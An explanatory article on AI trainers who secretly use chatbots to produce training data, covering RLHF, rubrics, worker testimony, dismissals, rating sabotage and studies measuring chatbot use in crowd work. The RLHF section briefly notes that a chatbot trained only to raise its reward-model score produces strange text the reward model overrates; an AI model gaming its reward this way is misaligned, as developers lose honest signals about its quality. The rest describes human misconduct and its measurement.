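# AI trainers who use chatbots to do their work: the New Scientist report of June 2026 and the evidence behind it

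## What AI trainers are paid to produce

In June 2026 New Scientist published testimony from people who are paid to make training material for AI models and secretly use chatbots such as ChatGPT to do it. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarizes the magazine's case that the practice seems fairly widespread and could make future AI tools less effective.

AI trainers write, rate or check material used to train or test AI models, usually as contractors. The job title is recent. Scale AI, one of the industry's big firms, was still renaming its "fact checker" vacancies to "AI trainer" in early 2025, according to Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025).

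### Why the internet is not enough

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, starts out as a huge set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer has the model predict each next word or piece of a word in a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the word or piece that actually came next slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because these help it predict the text.

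Pretraining produces a model that continues text. If asked for the capital of Peru, it may answer, or it may add four more quiz questions, since web pages contain both. Fine-tuning, which is later training on a smaller and carefully chosen set of examples, turns it into a model that answers questions and follows instructions. The simplest version uses the same prediction procedure as pretraining, but the text consists of conversations in which an assistant replies well.

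Developers buy text from people even though they already have the internet, partly because the internet mostly holds finished work. A consultant's report may be published online, but the judgement calls behind it almost never are. Developers also want people to evaluate their own model's recent answers, and those evaluations can't be found on the web.

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers, gives a further reason. Around early 2025, people in the industry began to worry that progress was levelling off. Training on human grades had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can automatically check whether a program runs, so a model can improve by trial and error. Nobody has a test like that for advertising copy or financial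 analysis, so AI companies set out to make some. They now collectively pay professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their field looks like.

### Written answers and conversations

The most direct product is an example answer, known in the trade as a "golden output". The trainer takes a prompt, or makes one up, and writes the reply an ideal chatbot would give. In fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the trainer's words, including habits of phrasing, just as it earlier learned to predict text from the web. A developer can also keep a golden output out of training and use it as the reference when grading a test. Some trainers add a "reasoning trace", which records every step they took to reach the answer, written as if the chatbot were thinking to itself. The model can then take similar steps on similar tasks.

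In other projects the trainer plays the user and talks with a model. These conversations supply realistic prompts, and other trainers rate or rewrite the model's replies. Some of this work involves speech. One aspiring screenwriter told Dzieza he had recorded himself asking a pretend chatbot for a fitness plan while pots and pans clanged in the kitchen. Another worker listened to minute-long clips at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each speaker started and stopped. He assumed, without being told, that this would help a voice model take turns naturally.

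Developers often want only the requests that their model gets wrong, which workers call "stumpers". If every attempt at an exercise earns full marks, the training procedure has no better attempt to reinforce, so the model learns nothing. Finding failures takes patience because they occur in odd places. A model that handles advanced physics questions may still tell a traveller to change between train lines that don't connect. Stumpers also get harder to find as models improve. One linguist had been submitting three or four a week with their grading criteria, but by late 2025 was lucky to manage one, and then the project ended.

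### Ratings, and where one of them goes

Rating asks for less writing. The trainer reads several answers to the same prompt and judges which is better, or scores each one.

Project Lily, an OpenAI rating project with hundreds of contractors, shows what such a task involves. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media that September, describes the work using leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts. A contractor opens a dashboard, picks a task and sees what a real ChatGPT user typed, sometimes a whole conversation. The contractor doesn't see the username, but may see a summary of what the user had asked the chatbot about before. The contractor writes a short account of what the user seems to want, then rates a set of ChatGPT's replies and explains the ratings in a critique. The scale runs from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's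 *Inside Project Lily*.

The raters judge replies largely on manner, marking them down for flattery, emojis, a patronising tone, stock chatbot phrasing and invented experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but it may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to". Lily's raters flag only obvious factual mistakes, so Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team checks facts. Some raters elsewhere do check facts. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist who rated real chats on Scale AI's platform Outlier, told Nieman Lab that she looked up the science and the maths, and that an answer about Hamlet's soliloquy had to agree with current thinking on the play.

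This invented example follows a single rating through to the finished chatbot. The steps after the rater's follow the textbook method, though individual developers may depart from it. A user asks how to fix a soup that is too salty. Reply A opens with a chef's reminiscence, and reply B just gives the advice. The rater scores A at 3 and B at 6 and writes a line or two explaining why.

The developer stores the prompt, the two replies and a record that the rater preferred B. A large collection of such records is called preference data. Developers often keep the ranking of the replies and discard the scores, because one rater may give a 5 where another gives a 3, though both would probably agree on which soup advice was better.

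Next comes the reward model. This is a second model, which takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out one number, r, for how good the reply is. Its training rests on a formula that turns two such numbers into a prediction about the rater:

probability that the rater prefers B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If the two replies have equal numbers, the formula gives 50%. A lead of 1 for reply B gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the raters' verdicts across many thousands of pairs. The reward model can then score replies that no human has read, to prompts the raters never saw.

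In the last step, the chatbot writes new replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Learning from scores like this is called reinforcement learning, and the whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's starting point, because a chatbot trained only to raise its score tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) credits RLHF with giving ChatGPT its humanlike fluency.

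The verdict on the soup therefore affects the chatbot only indirectly, through the reward model. Like every other rater's verdict, it very slightly shifts how the reward model scores replies, and the model then scores far more replies than the raters ever could. One careless rating hardly matters, but a bias that many raters share would carry through to the chatbot.

### Rubrics and invented offices

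A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. In Partika's example, a cover letter had to use the experience that the job description asked for, make grammatical sense and have the right tone. Each criterion can be worth points, so a letter that earns seven out of ten gets a reward of 0.7. Another model can do the grading.

A rubric is the closest thing developers have to the automatic check that worked so well for software. A rating covers only the replies the rater sees, but a developer can apply a rubric to every new attempt at the same task, thousands of times over. The developer can use the points as the score in reinforcement learning, or keep the task out of training and use them as a test result.

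Some of the people Dzieza interviewed write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others use them to grade chatbot answers. On some projects one person does nearly everything. A former journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya joined hundreds of people who were each writing a prompt, the ideal response and the detailed checklist that defined it. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results.

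The most elaborate product is a made-up workplace. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals as AI trainers, calls this work world-building. A team of lawyers, bankers or teachers gets email accounts, calendars and chat apps and role-plays a team in its profession, producing a hundred or more documents for a corporate project. One of Mercor's examples is a fictional mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team uses the slide decks, meeting notes and forecasts to set tasks that a model working inside the simulated company will fail, then writes the rubrics and golden outputs for those tasks. One worker described several 16-hour days of this work. Dzieza came across a reference to "Management Consulting World No. 133", which suggests there are many of these worlds.

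Smaller versions exist for other professions. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, works on one, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. Her team writes tasks around fictional cases, such as asking a model to write the social and developmental history of a primary-school pupil who needs an individual education plan. The accompanying file contains notes from interviews with the parent and the pupil, a review of school records and a medical report. A separate team reviews the model's answers.

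A developer can use scenarios like these to train or test a model, judging its attempt against a rubric or a golden output. The files are fictional, since a real pupil's medical report is confidential and companies guard their working documents. Vendors do sometimes ask for real material. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes a Mercor advertisement seeking a start-up's technology chief or co-founder who could authorise access to a substantial codebase.

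Plenty of work fits none of these categories. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes journalists who had labelled faults in AI-generated videos for Meta, corrected transcripts of speech in many accents for xAI's chatbot Grok, and anonymised images for the company Invisible Technologies.

### From developer to contractor

AI developers buy most of this through data vendors, companies that recruit AI trainers and supply their work. Scale AI, whose customers have included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, runs Outlier. Its rival Surge AI runs the platform Data Annotation Tech. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a jobs platform for engineers, has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. Direct contracts with developers, like the one the trainer who worked on Grok had with xAI, seem to be uncommon.

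The chain can include more companies. For Project Lily, OpenAI uses Mercor, which uses a recruiting firm called Crossing Hurdles, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. The LinkedIn post that first led Katya to Mercor also carried the name Crossing Hurdles. Google's raters work for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, according to a September 2025 Guardian article that Casilli reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

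Managers refer to the developer only as "the client" and give projects codenames. Trainers who work out who the client is may not tell even their colleagues. Orders come in bursts. For example, a developer that finds its model weak at chemistry pays a vendor for chemists, who work until they have produced enough for a batch. Work then stops while the developer checks how the batch affected the model. In its next order, the developer may ask for something slightly different, or for organic chemists only.

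The kind of people who do this work has also changed. Early in the AI boom, according to TechCrunch, vendors hired people in poor countries for fairly simple labelling. Mercor was among the first to recruit highly skilled professionals in the United States, and most of its competitors have followed. By November 2025, OpenAI was reportedly working with Juilliard music students and former investment bankers, according to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025). *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that the recruiting was still going on a year later.

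It is hard to say how many people do this work. Mercor says it has around 30,000 professionals working each week. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, but that figure seems to include everyone registered with the company, so it can't be compared with a weekly count. In 2025, about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta on a single project through Mercor. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that 404 Media obtained.

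Adding up the vendors' totals would count many people several times. A screenwriter whose account Longreads (2026) excerpted worked on seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Headcounts also exaggerate the amount of work, because for most of Mercor's contractors it looks much more like a side job than a full-time one. Mercor pays them more than $2 million a day, according to a Bloomberg figure in Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*. Spread over 30,000 people, that is about $470 each per week, or some ten hours at the $45 an hour in the advertisement that Katya answered. This estimate is rough, since the two Mercor figures may date from different months.

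## What the workers told New Scientist and 404 Media

New Scientist ran its article under the headline "People training new AI models admit they just get chatbots to do it". In it, three AI trainers speak under the pseudonyms Alice, Bob and Carol. HuffPost Greece retells what each of them said, and a forum thread started by a user called Infrapink contains some of the original English. Three months later, 404 Media published accounts from contractors on OpenAI projects, along with parts of the rules they work under.

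### Alice, Bob and Carol

Alice has ChatGPT complete her training tasks and feels "not in the slightest" guilty about it. She describes the practice as very widespread. She thinks the companies care, because every one she has worked for had clear rules on it and was visibly trying to catch people, but she doubts they can stop it. She thinks they catch only "the sloppiest of users", because anyone who knows the usual signs of chatbot prose can tell the chatbot to avoid them. She also thinks companies that want quality data should offer quality contracts.

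Alice is a reliable source on her own habits and the rules her employers gave her, but a less reliable one on how many others do the same. Companies that expect cheating might write rules and run checks whether one trainer in fifty cheats or one in two. Her confidence about detection also weakens her estimate, because if careful users leave no trace in their work, she can't spot them either. She would know only about careless users and those who confide in her.

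Bob worked for Outlier, the Scale AI platform. He started on ordinary training tasks and used AI for them, against the rules. Outlier then promoted him to a leadership role, where part of his job was to catch workers doing the same. The platform tracked its workers with Hubstaff, a program that takes screenshots of a worker's desktop at random intervals, and Bob found chatbots in some of the screenshots he checked. He said management "vacillated between light tolerance to outright banning".

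Of the three, Bob was best placed to see how other workers behaved. Screenshots taken at random moments are a fair sample of what is on workers' screens, and counting them would have given a rough idea of how many had a chatbot open, but HuffPost Greece reports no count from him. When Bob was promoted, either nobody at Outlier had noticed his own use of AI or nobody minded. His remark about management is consistent with either.

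Carol began by having an AI model check her work for mistakes against the project's guidelines. She said she was terrified of being left without an income, and after that it became easier to put everything through an LLM. Many of her current projects involve inventing scenarios, and she uses one LLM to help create the scenario and another to help create the accompanying files. She feels somewhat guilty, but says that at the start she mostly wanted to be sure she wasn't making errors.

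Scenarios with supporting files are the same sort of product as Mercor's invented companies. If LLMs invent both the scenario and the files, the vendor gets a model's idea of such files instead of a professional's. How far this applies to Carol depends on how much she rewrites. She says only that the models help her, which could mean they suggest a few details or write nearly all of it.

New Scientist also asked Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham about the danger to future models. He thought outright collapse was probably not happening in the real world.

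### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

Cox published his article on the dismissals on 22 September 2026, eight days after he revealed Project Lily. He spoke to three contractors who worked on various projects for OpenAI, at least two of whom worked for Mercor. 404 Media withheld the contractors' names because they did not have permission to talk to the press.

These projects have two layers of contractors. Evaluators do the rating, and reviewers check their work, which includes catching people who use AI. All three sources told Cox that reviewers are told not to use AI themselves. Two said people had lost their jobs for using it.

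One contractor said they saw people use AI "all the time" and called it "pretty much the one thing" that gets a person thrown off a project immediately. The contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Many contractors also post an example on Slack and ask others whether it is AI-generated. One contractor said the answer is usually yes.

One of the three, a contractor who admitted using AI while helping to train OpenAI's models, had lost work this way. They showed Cox what they presented as their termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor told Cox that they had needed "a little boost" and were not a bad person or worker. They had felt no joy in the work and no sense of contributing to society.

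The letter's term "authenticity" is vague. It could refer to chatbot text, work done by somebody else, or a worker's false identity. Only the contractor's own account connects the letter to AI. That account is believable because the contractor is admitting to breaking the rules.

Cox's evidence suggests that the vendors dismissed the contractors, although People Matters' *OpenAI fires contractors for using AI to train AI models* attributes the dismissals to OpenAI. The contractor's letter came from their employer, and a Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the company immediately removes from a project anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. The spokesperson also said that Mercor's contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that the company invests heavily in detecting misuse.

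Mercor made that statement on the record, so it is better evidence about the company's rules than anonymous workers' accounts. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because Mercor sells human judgement to AI developers and has a reason to sound strict to them. The spokesperson did not say how many people the company had removed or how it confirms a case.

### Seven witnesses

A fourth contractor, who sabotaged ratings, also spoke to Cox, so the two articles rest on seven anonymous people at most. Four of them, Alice, Bob, Carol and the contractor with the letter, say they used AI to do the work. Their accounts are enough to show that the practice exists, because people don't often invent a confession that could cost them their income, and these four confessed to two different publications. They also agree with what Cox heard from the contractors who only watched their colleagues. The evidence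 for the rules also includes the internal document and Mercor's statement.

The workers describe methods that anyone with an ordinary chatbot account could use. Alice gives ChatGPT an extra instruction about style, and Carol divides a project between two LLMs. None of the workers describes special software or an organised scheme.

We can't tell from these seven accounts how common the practice is, because they would be much the same whether 5% of trainers used chatbots or 60% did. A journalist working on such a story looks for people who have used a chatbot, and a trainer who does all of her own work has nothing to report.

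The contractor who spoke of "tons" among thousands comes closest to giving a rate, but the words are too vague to calculate one. In a group of 5,000, 50 dismissals might feel like a lot to a colleague who keeps hearing about them, and that would be 1% of the group, while 500 would be 10%. Either figure would also miss workers who used chatbots without being caught and include any whom reviewers had wrongly accused.

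The Slack channels have a similar problem, because contractors post examples that already look suspicious to them. Many yes answers therefore don't show how common chatbot use is in the work overall. The answers are also colleagues' opinions, and Cox doesn't report any check on whether they were right.

### Company replies and later reporting

Apart from Mercor, the companies have said little about chatbot use by trainers. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the 404 Media report, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. HuffPost Greece includes no reply from any company to the New Scientist witnesses. International Business Times and People Matters retold Cox's story without finding new witnesses.

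In October and November 2026, reporting on Scale AI and Mercor dealt mostly with surveillance and working conditions, but some of it is relevant to Bob's story. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* describes a study of Outlier by DiPLab, which researches the human labour behind AI, and Reversing.Works, which reverse-engineers gig-work apps to see what data they collect. Thirty-five Outlier workers in 12 European countries shared their computers' network traffic with the researchers. According to the study, Outlier's monitoring includes keystrokes, mouse movements and screen captures, mainly through a program called FullStory.

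That supports Bob's claim that Outlier watches its workers closely, although he named a different program. Simone Robutti of Reversing.Works told La Nación that Outlier can't use FullStory to track people outside its own website, whereas Hubstaff takes screenshots of the whole desktop. The researchers were investigating privacy, so their findings neither support nor contradict what Bob said about chatbots.

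Scale AI did not answer the questions La Nación sent through Meta. It did respond to related privacy complaints that the campaign group noyb and its partners filed in four European countries on 27 October. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* reports that the company called the allegations unfounded and inaccurate. The company said that workers know about Outlier's practices and consent to them, and that the tools are standard for verifying identity, preventing fraud and paying people correctly.

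According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), the Yale researcher Julián Posada found that Outlier's terms allow the platform to delay or suspend payment during an investigation. They also let it close an account immediately, for any reason and without warning. Posada says the same sentence appeared in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, another platform that Scale AI ran. A trainer suspected of using a chatbot could therefore lose access to both work and pay before anyone had established whether they had used one.

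Infobae also describes a Texas lawsuit over the wages and employment status of Mercor's contractors. The plaintiffs allege that the company monitors contractors' screens with a program called Insightful. It is unknown whether Insightful is among the tools Mercor's spokesperson was referring to.

### What counts as chatbot outsourcing

The workers don't all mean the same thing by "using AI". Alice has a chatbot do the task, while Carol at first had one check a task she had already done. Anyone counting cases has to decide which of these uses to include.

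Chatbot outsourcing is when a trainer has a chatbot produce all or part of the work a company is paying her to produce herself, without telling the company.

In full replacement, the clearest case, the trainer pastes the task into a chatbot and submits the output, perhaps after asking for fewer em dashes. In drafting, the chatbot writes a first version and the trainer edits it. Drafting counts too, but unlike full replacement it is a matter of degree, because it depends on how much of the chatbot's contribution the trainer keeps. Heavy editing can leave almost none of it.

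Checking, grammar correction and translation are harder to classify, and the rules for workers don't follow the definition closely. The strictest wording is in the internal document Cox quotes, which bars reviewers from using AI, "including Grammarly and AI translation", when they review work or write feedback and comments. Grammarly is a program that corrects and rephrases writing. Mercor's statement appears narrower, since it concerns using LLMs or AI to "complete" projects and tasks.

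| What the AI does | Chatbot outsourcing? | Reviewers' rules quoted by Cox | Mercor's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the whole task | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Drafts text that the trainer edits | Yes, for the part that stays in | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Checks finished work | No, if the trainer decides on and makes the changes | Forbidden under the general ban | Unclear |
| Corrects grammar | Usually not, unless the company is paying for the wording | Forbidden by name | Unclear |
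| Translates | Depends on whether the company is paying for a judgement or for the language | Forbidden by name | Unclear |

The ban on Grammarly and translation comes from instructions to reviewers. The contractors whose work the reviewers check may face the same list or a looser one. Mercor's contracts may also be more specific than its spokesperson was. Still, the rules vary enough that two people who say they "broke the AI rules" could have done very different things.

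#### Carol's first use

When Carol started, she did the work herself and had an AI model compare it with the guidelines. One way to judge whether a worker has outsourced a task is to see what remains without the chatbot's contribution. Carol's early work would still have been complete, possibly with a few mistakes, so she had not outsourced it, though she may well have broken a rule. Her current projects might lose a good part of the scenario and the files.

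The line between the two is easy to cross without noticing. Suppose the model reports that a paragraph breaks guideline 7. Carol still wrote the paragraph if she fixes it herself, but not if she pastes in the model's corrected version. After a month of this, the model might be writing half of what she submits without her ever deciding to hand over the work. Carol's account, in which checking came first and everything else followed, fits this pattern quite well.

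Checking is also riskier in rating than in writing, because a rating is so small that a check can change all of it. Suppose the rater in the salty-soup example asks a chatbot whether she was right to mark down the chef's reminiscence, the chatbot says she wasn't, and she changes her answer. The developer now stores the chatbot's preference, although she asked only for a check. The record would look the same if she had changed her mind on her own.

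Raters usually have to justify their choice in writing, as the Outlier instructions quoted by La Nación require, and they could use a chatbot for either the choice or the justification. If the rater chooses and the chatbot writes the justification, the justification reads like machine text, but the preference that trains the reward model is still human. If the chatbot chooses and the rater writes the justification herself, the preference is the chatbot's, though everything a reviewer can read looks human. This second kind of outsourcing does more harm to the preference data, but a reviewer who goes by the writing would be more likely to catch the first.

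#### A translation tool

A Polish chemist who rates a chatbot's answers to chemistry questions might read English well but write it slowly. She could decide which answer is better, write her reasons in Polish and submit an AI translation in English.

The company hired her for her knowledge of chemistry and got it. Without the tool, she would still have had her verdict and reasons, but in the wrong language, so her use of it is not chatbot outsourcing by the definition. If she worked as a reviewer under the rules that Cox quotes, however, it would be a clear violation, just as having ChatGPT write the whole review would be.

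The rule has some basis even in this case. A translation tool may leave out a reviewer's doubt or turn a hesitant objection into a firm one. A supervisor also can't easily tell a translated comment from one that a chatbot made up, so a complete ban is simpler to enforce than one with an exception for reviewers who only translate their own comments.

The answer changes if the company is paying for the language itself. Outlier advertises work in Tagalog in the Philippines and in Swahili in Tanzania, according to Infobae. If a project asks for natural Swahili and the trainer writes in English and submits a machine translation, the model learns from machine-made Swahili. That is fully chatbot outsourcing, even though the trainer came up with every idea in the text. Similarly, grammar correction hardly matters in a rater's comment, but it matters in a golden output because the model learns the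 wording itself, including any phrases the correction tool tends to use.

These cases could inflate estimates of how many trainers outsource their work. A vendor that counted everyone it removed for using AI would include translators and Grammarly users along with people like Alice. A survey that asked trainers whether they had ever used AI on a task would have the same problem.

#### Permitted help

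Some AI use is part of the job. A Spanish mathematician who works for Outlier told La Nación that he often gets a topic and writes a prompt about it. A model then produces two answers, at least one of which has to contain an error, and he grades both and picks the better one. The model writes most of the text in the resulting record, but everyone involved knows which parts. The company pays him for the prompt and the judgement, which are his own work.

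Bob's managers complicate the condition about secrecy. A trainer whose manager tolerates AI might use it openly within the team, but the developer at the other end of the chain could still believe it was buying human work. Since the developer will train a model on the result, it makes sense to ask what the developer knows, and a team leader's tolerance does not turn outsourcing into permitted help.

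### Borrowed accounts, random clicks and sabotage

Trainers can also cheat without a chatbot. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Outlier. The work done through these accounts may still be entirely human, but the vendor is mistaken about who is doing it, which matters if it is paying for, say, a native speaker or a qualified nurse.

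The fourth contractor who spoke to Cox had trained models for various AI companies and sometimes deliberately picked the worst response to sabotage the training. At other times they paid no attention and chose at random. They had felt guilty about this kind of work at the start. They weren't sure how much difference they made, since hundreds of other people were rating too, but International Business Times quotes them as adding that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

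This contractor both clicked at random and sabotaged ratings by deliberately picking the worst answer. Random clicking requires no reading, but a rater has to read the answers and judge them properly to pick the worst one. Sabotage therefore takes about as much effort as honest work, and it does more damage per rating than random clicking.

A worked example shows how much more. Suppose honest raters prefer reply B over reply A 88% of the time, which in the reward model's formula is a lead of about 2, and that one rating in ten comes from someone who clicks at random. The share of ratings that favour B is then:

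0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.842

A reward model that fits this share gives B a lead of about 1.7. Now suppose that one rating in ten comes from a saboteur, who reverses whatever an honest rater would have said:

0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.804

B's lead falls to about 1.4. Sabotage reduces the lead by nearly twice as much as random clicking does, but B is still clearly ahead. Random clicks can shrink the lead towards zero but can't reverse it unless every rating is random, in which case chance decides the winner. Saboteurs reverse the lead only when they supply more than half of the ratings.

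So the contractor's doubts about making a difference seem justified, at least on a project with hundreds of raters. On a small specialist project, where a few people might supply most of the ratings on a topic, one determined saboteur could have a much larger effect. The calculation also assumes that the bad ratings come from a minority acting alone, but raters who all consult the same chatbot would tend to share its mistakes.

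## How common the practice is

"Many AI trainers use chatbots" could mean that a large share of trainers have done so at least once, or that chatbots produce a large share of the work. The first could be true without the second, because most trainers could have tried it once or twice while people still did nearly all of the work.

Nobody seems to have published either figure for AI trainers. The available measurements cover crowd workers, who do short paid tasks on open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, often for academic researchers.

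### Medical summaries in 2023

The best-known estimate, from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), dates from about 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers, from the Swiss technical university EPFL, paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to condense abstracts from a medical journal into about 100 words. They received 48 summaries from 44 workers and kept 46 after removing duplicates. They estimated that workers had produced 33 to 46% of these with an LLM.

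The team picked this task because it is tedious for a person and easy for ChatGPT. Horta Ribeiro had also used it in a study before ChatGPT existed, so the team had summaries that were certainly written by people.

Ready-made detectors did badly. GPTZero, a commercial one, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. So they built their own classifier by training a small language model to distinguish human-written text from machine-written text. The human examples were 128 of the old summaries and the 16 original abstracts. For the machine examples, the researchers gave ChatGPT the instructions the workers had received and collected 320 summaries. The classifier estimates the probability that a summary is machine-written. It was right about 99% of the time on examples held back from training, and 97% of the time when the abstracts were also new to it.

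The range of 33 to 46% comes from using two thresholds for counting a summary as machine-made. The classifier gives 21 of the 46 summaries a probability above 50% of being machine-made, and 15 a probability above 98%. The range doesn't include the uncertainty from having so few summaries. The 95% confidence interval, which covers the true shares that fit a sample of this size reasonably well, is 31 to 61% for the 50% threshold and 20 to 45% for the 98% threshold.

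The researchers also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which the classifier did not use. Five workers' summaries contained no pasted text, and the classifier marked all five as human. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a third of human summaries would still label all five correctly about 13% of the time. The pasted summaries are stronger evidence. Some workers had pasted in pieces of the abstract and rearranged them, so the researchers measured the longest passage that each summary shared with its abstract. In 13 pasted summaries the overlap was below 10%, and the classifier marked 10 of those as machine-made. Their text had come from somewhere other than the abstract. ChatGPT is the likely source, though a worker could have typed a summary in a word processor and pasted it in.

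A month later the team repeated the task on Prolific with a larger group of 168 workers and gave them no instruction about AI. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team's new classifier flagged 33% of the summaries, with an interval from 26 to 40%. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text during the task and 9% of the others. Later that July the team ran a second round with 720 workers, mainly to test ways of preventing chatbot use. The estimate was 28% in the group that faced no restrictions.

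Around three in ten is a decent estimate for this task on Prolific in the summer of 2023, but not for crowd work in general, because the researchers deliberately chose a task that chatbots do well.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector misses some machine-made work and wrongly flags some human work. The share of machine-made work that it catches is its detection rate, and the share of human work that it wrongly flags is its false positive rate. The share it flags overall is a mixture:

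flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 40% of submissions, catches 80% of machine-made work and wrongly flags 10% of human work. The true share of machine-made work is then (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 43%. Among 1,000 submissions, about 429 are machine-made, of which the detector catches 343 and misses 86. It also wrongly flags 57 of the 571 human ones, for a total of 400 flags. The flagged share is close to the true share in this example because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

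The detector's false positives and missed cases don't cancel out when chatbot use is rare. If it flags 12% of submissions, the true share is only about 3%. Of the 120 flagged in every 1,000 submissions, roughly 97 would be human work.

In the Prolific study, the correction raised the estimate only from 33 to 35%, because the classifier made few mistakes in testing. But the researchers tested it on unedited ChatGPT output and on summaries from years earlier. If workers edited ChatGPT's output, the classifier may have missed more of it, in which case the true share would be higher.

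Getting a detector's error rates wrong can distort an estimate of AI use. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked several OpenAI models whether answers to seven surveys were AI-generated. People had answered four of the surveys in 2021, before ChatGPT, so any flag on those answers was almost certainly a mistake. GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged 6% of the 2021 answers on average and 31% of the answers from 2023 and 2024. After correcting for these mistaken flags, the AI-generated share of the later answers is 26% if the model caught every AI-generated answer and 33% if it caught 80% of them.

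GPT-4, a more capable model, flagged 42% of the answers from 2021. On one of the later surveys it flagged 32%, which is below its average for text that people had certainly written themselves, so the formula gives a negative share. GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged 49% of the answers to that same survey. Even GPT-3.5-Turbo's false positive rate ranged from 1% to 14% across the 2021 surveys, so it isn't safe to correct one set of answers using a rate measured on another.

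### What workers admit

Asking workers whether they used AI doesn't require a detector, but some won't tell the truth. In the second round on Prolific, the researchers asked all 720 workers afterwards whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay or their account. They could compare the replies with two strict signs of chatbot use. One was finishing faster than a person could plausibly read the abstract and type the summary. The other was pasted text that ended with four extra blank lines, which ChatGPT's website added when a user copied from it in a certain way.

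Thirty-one workers showed these signs, but only 11 of them admitted using AI. Another 31 admitted using it although neither the strict signs nor the classifier had flagged them. In the unrestricted group, 16% admitted using AI, while the classifier's estimate was 28%.

The wording of the question matters too. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of their participants reported using LLMs to help answer open-ended survey questions. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, published by Stanford's business school, reports that they recruited about 800 people on Prolific. About a quarter said they sometimes used AI for help with writing, and fewer than 10% said they used it very often. The 34% is therefore the share of people who do this at least some of the time, not the share of survey answers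 written with AI. It is easy to confuse with the share of machine-made summaries in the Prolific study, which is similar.

A newer survey produced a much lower figure. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026 for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. Of those they asked directly, 11% said they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study on the platform.

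The other workers took part in a list experiment, which hides whether any one person has admitted something. Each worker saw a few harmless statements and reported only how many were true. Some workers' lists also included the statement that they had used AI on a Prolific study. If adding that statement raised the average count by 0.2, for example, it would be true of about 20% of workers. The estimate was 14%, with an interval from 10 to 19%. That is too close to 11% to show that the extra privacy made people more candid.

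### What their chat histories contain

Sehgal and colleagues then looked at what workers had actually done. In an earlier study, Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week had donated their chat histories. The researchers persuaded 425 of them to share their Prolific records too, and 408 had usable data. These workers had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. For each submission, the researchers checked whether the worker had written to ChatGPT between starting and finishing. If so, they used an OpenAI model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied part of the answer in that conversation.

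By this measure 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions.

The 1% figure is more reliable. Workers wrote to ChatGPT during only 1.8% of submissions, so the share couldn't be higher than that even if all those chats were about the study. The 1% leaves out other chatbots, which three-quarters of the donors also used, but it includes any use that the study allowed. 40% of the assisted submissions contained just one exchange with ChatGPT, and many of those workers probably asked for help with a single answer and did the rest themselves.

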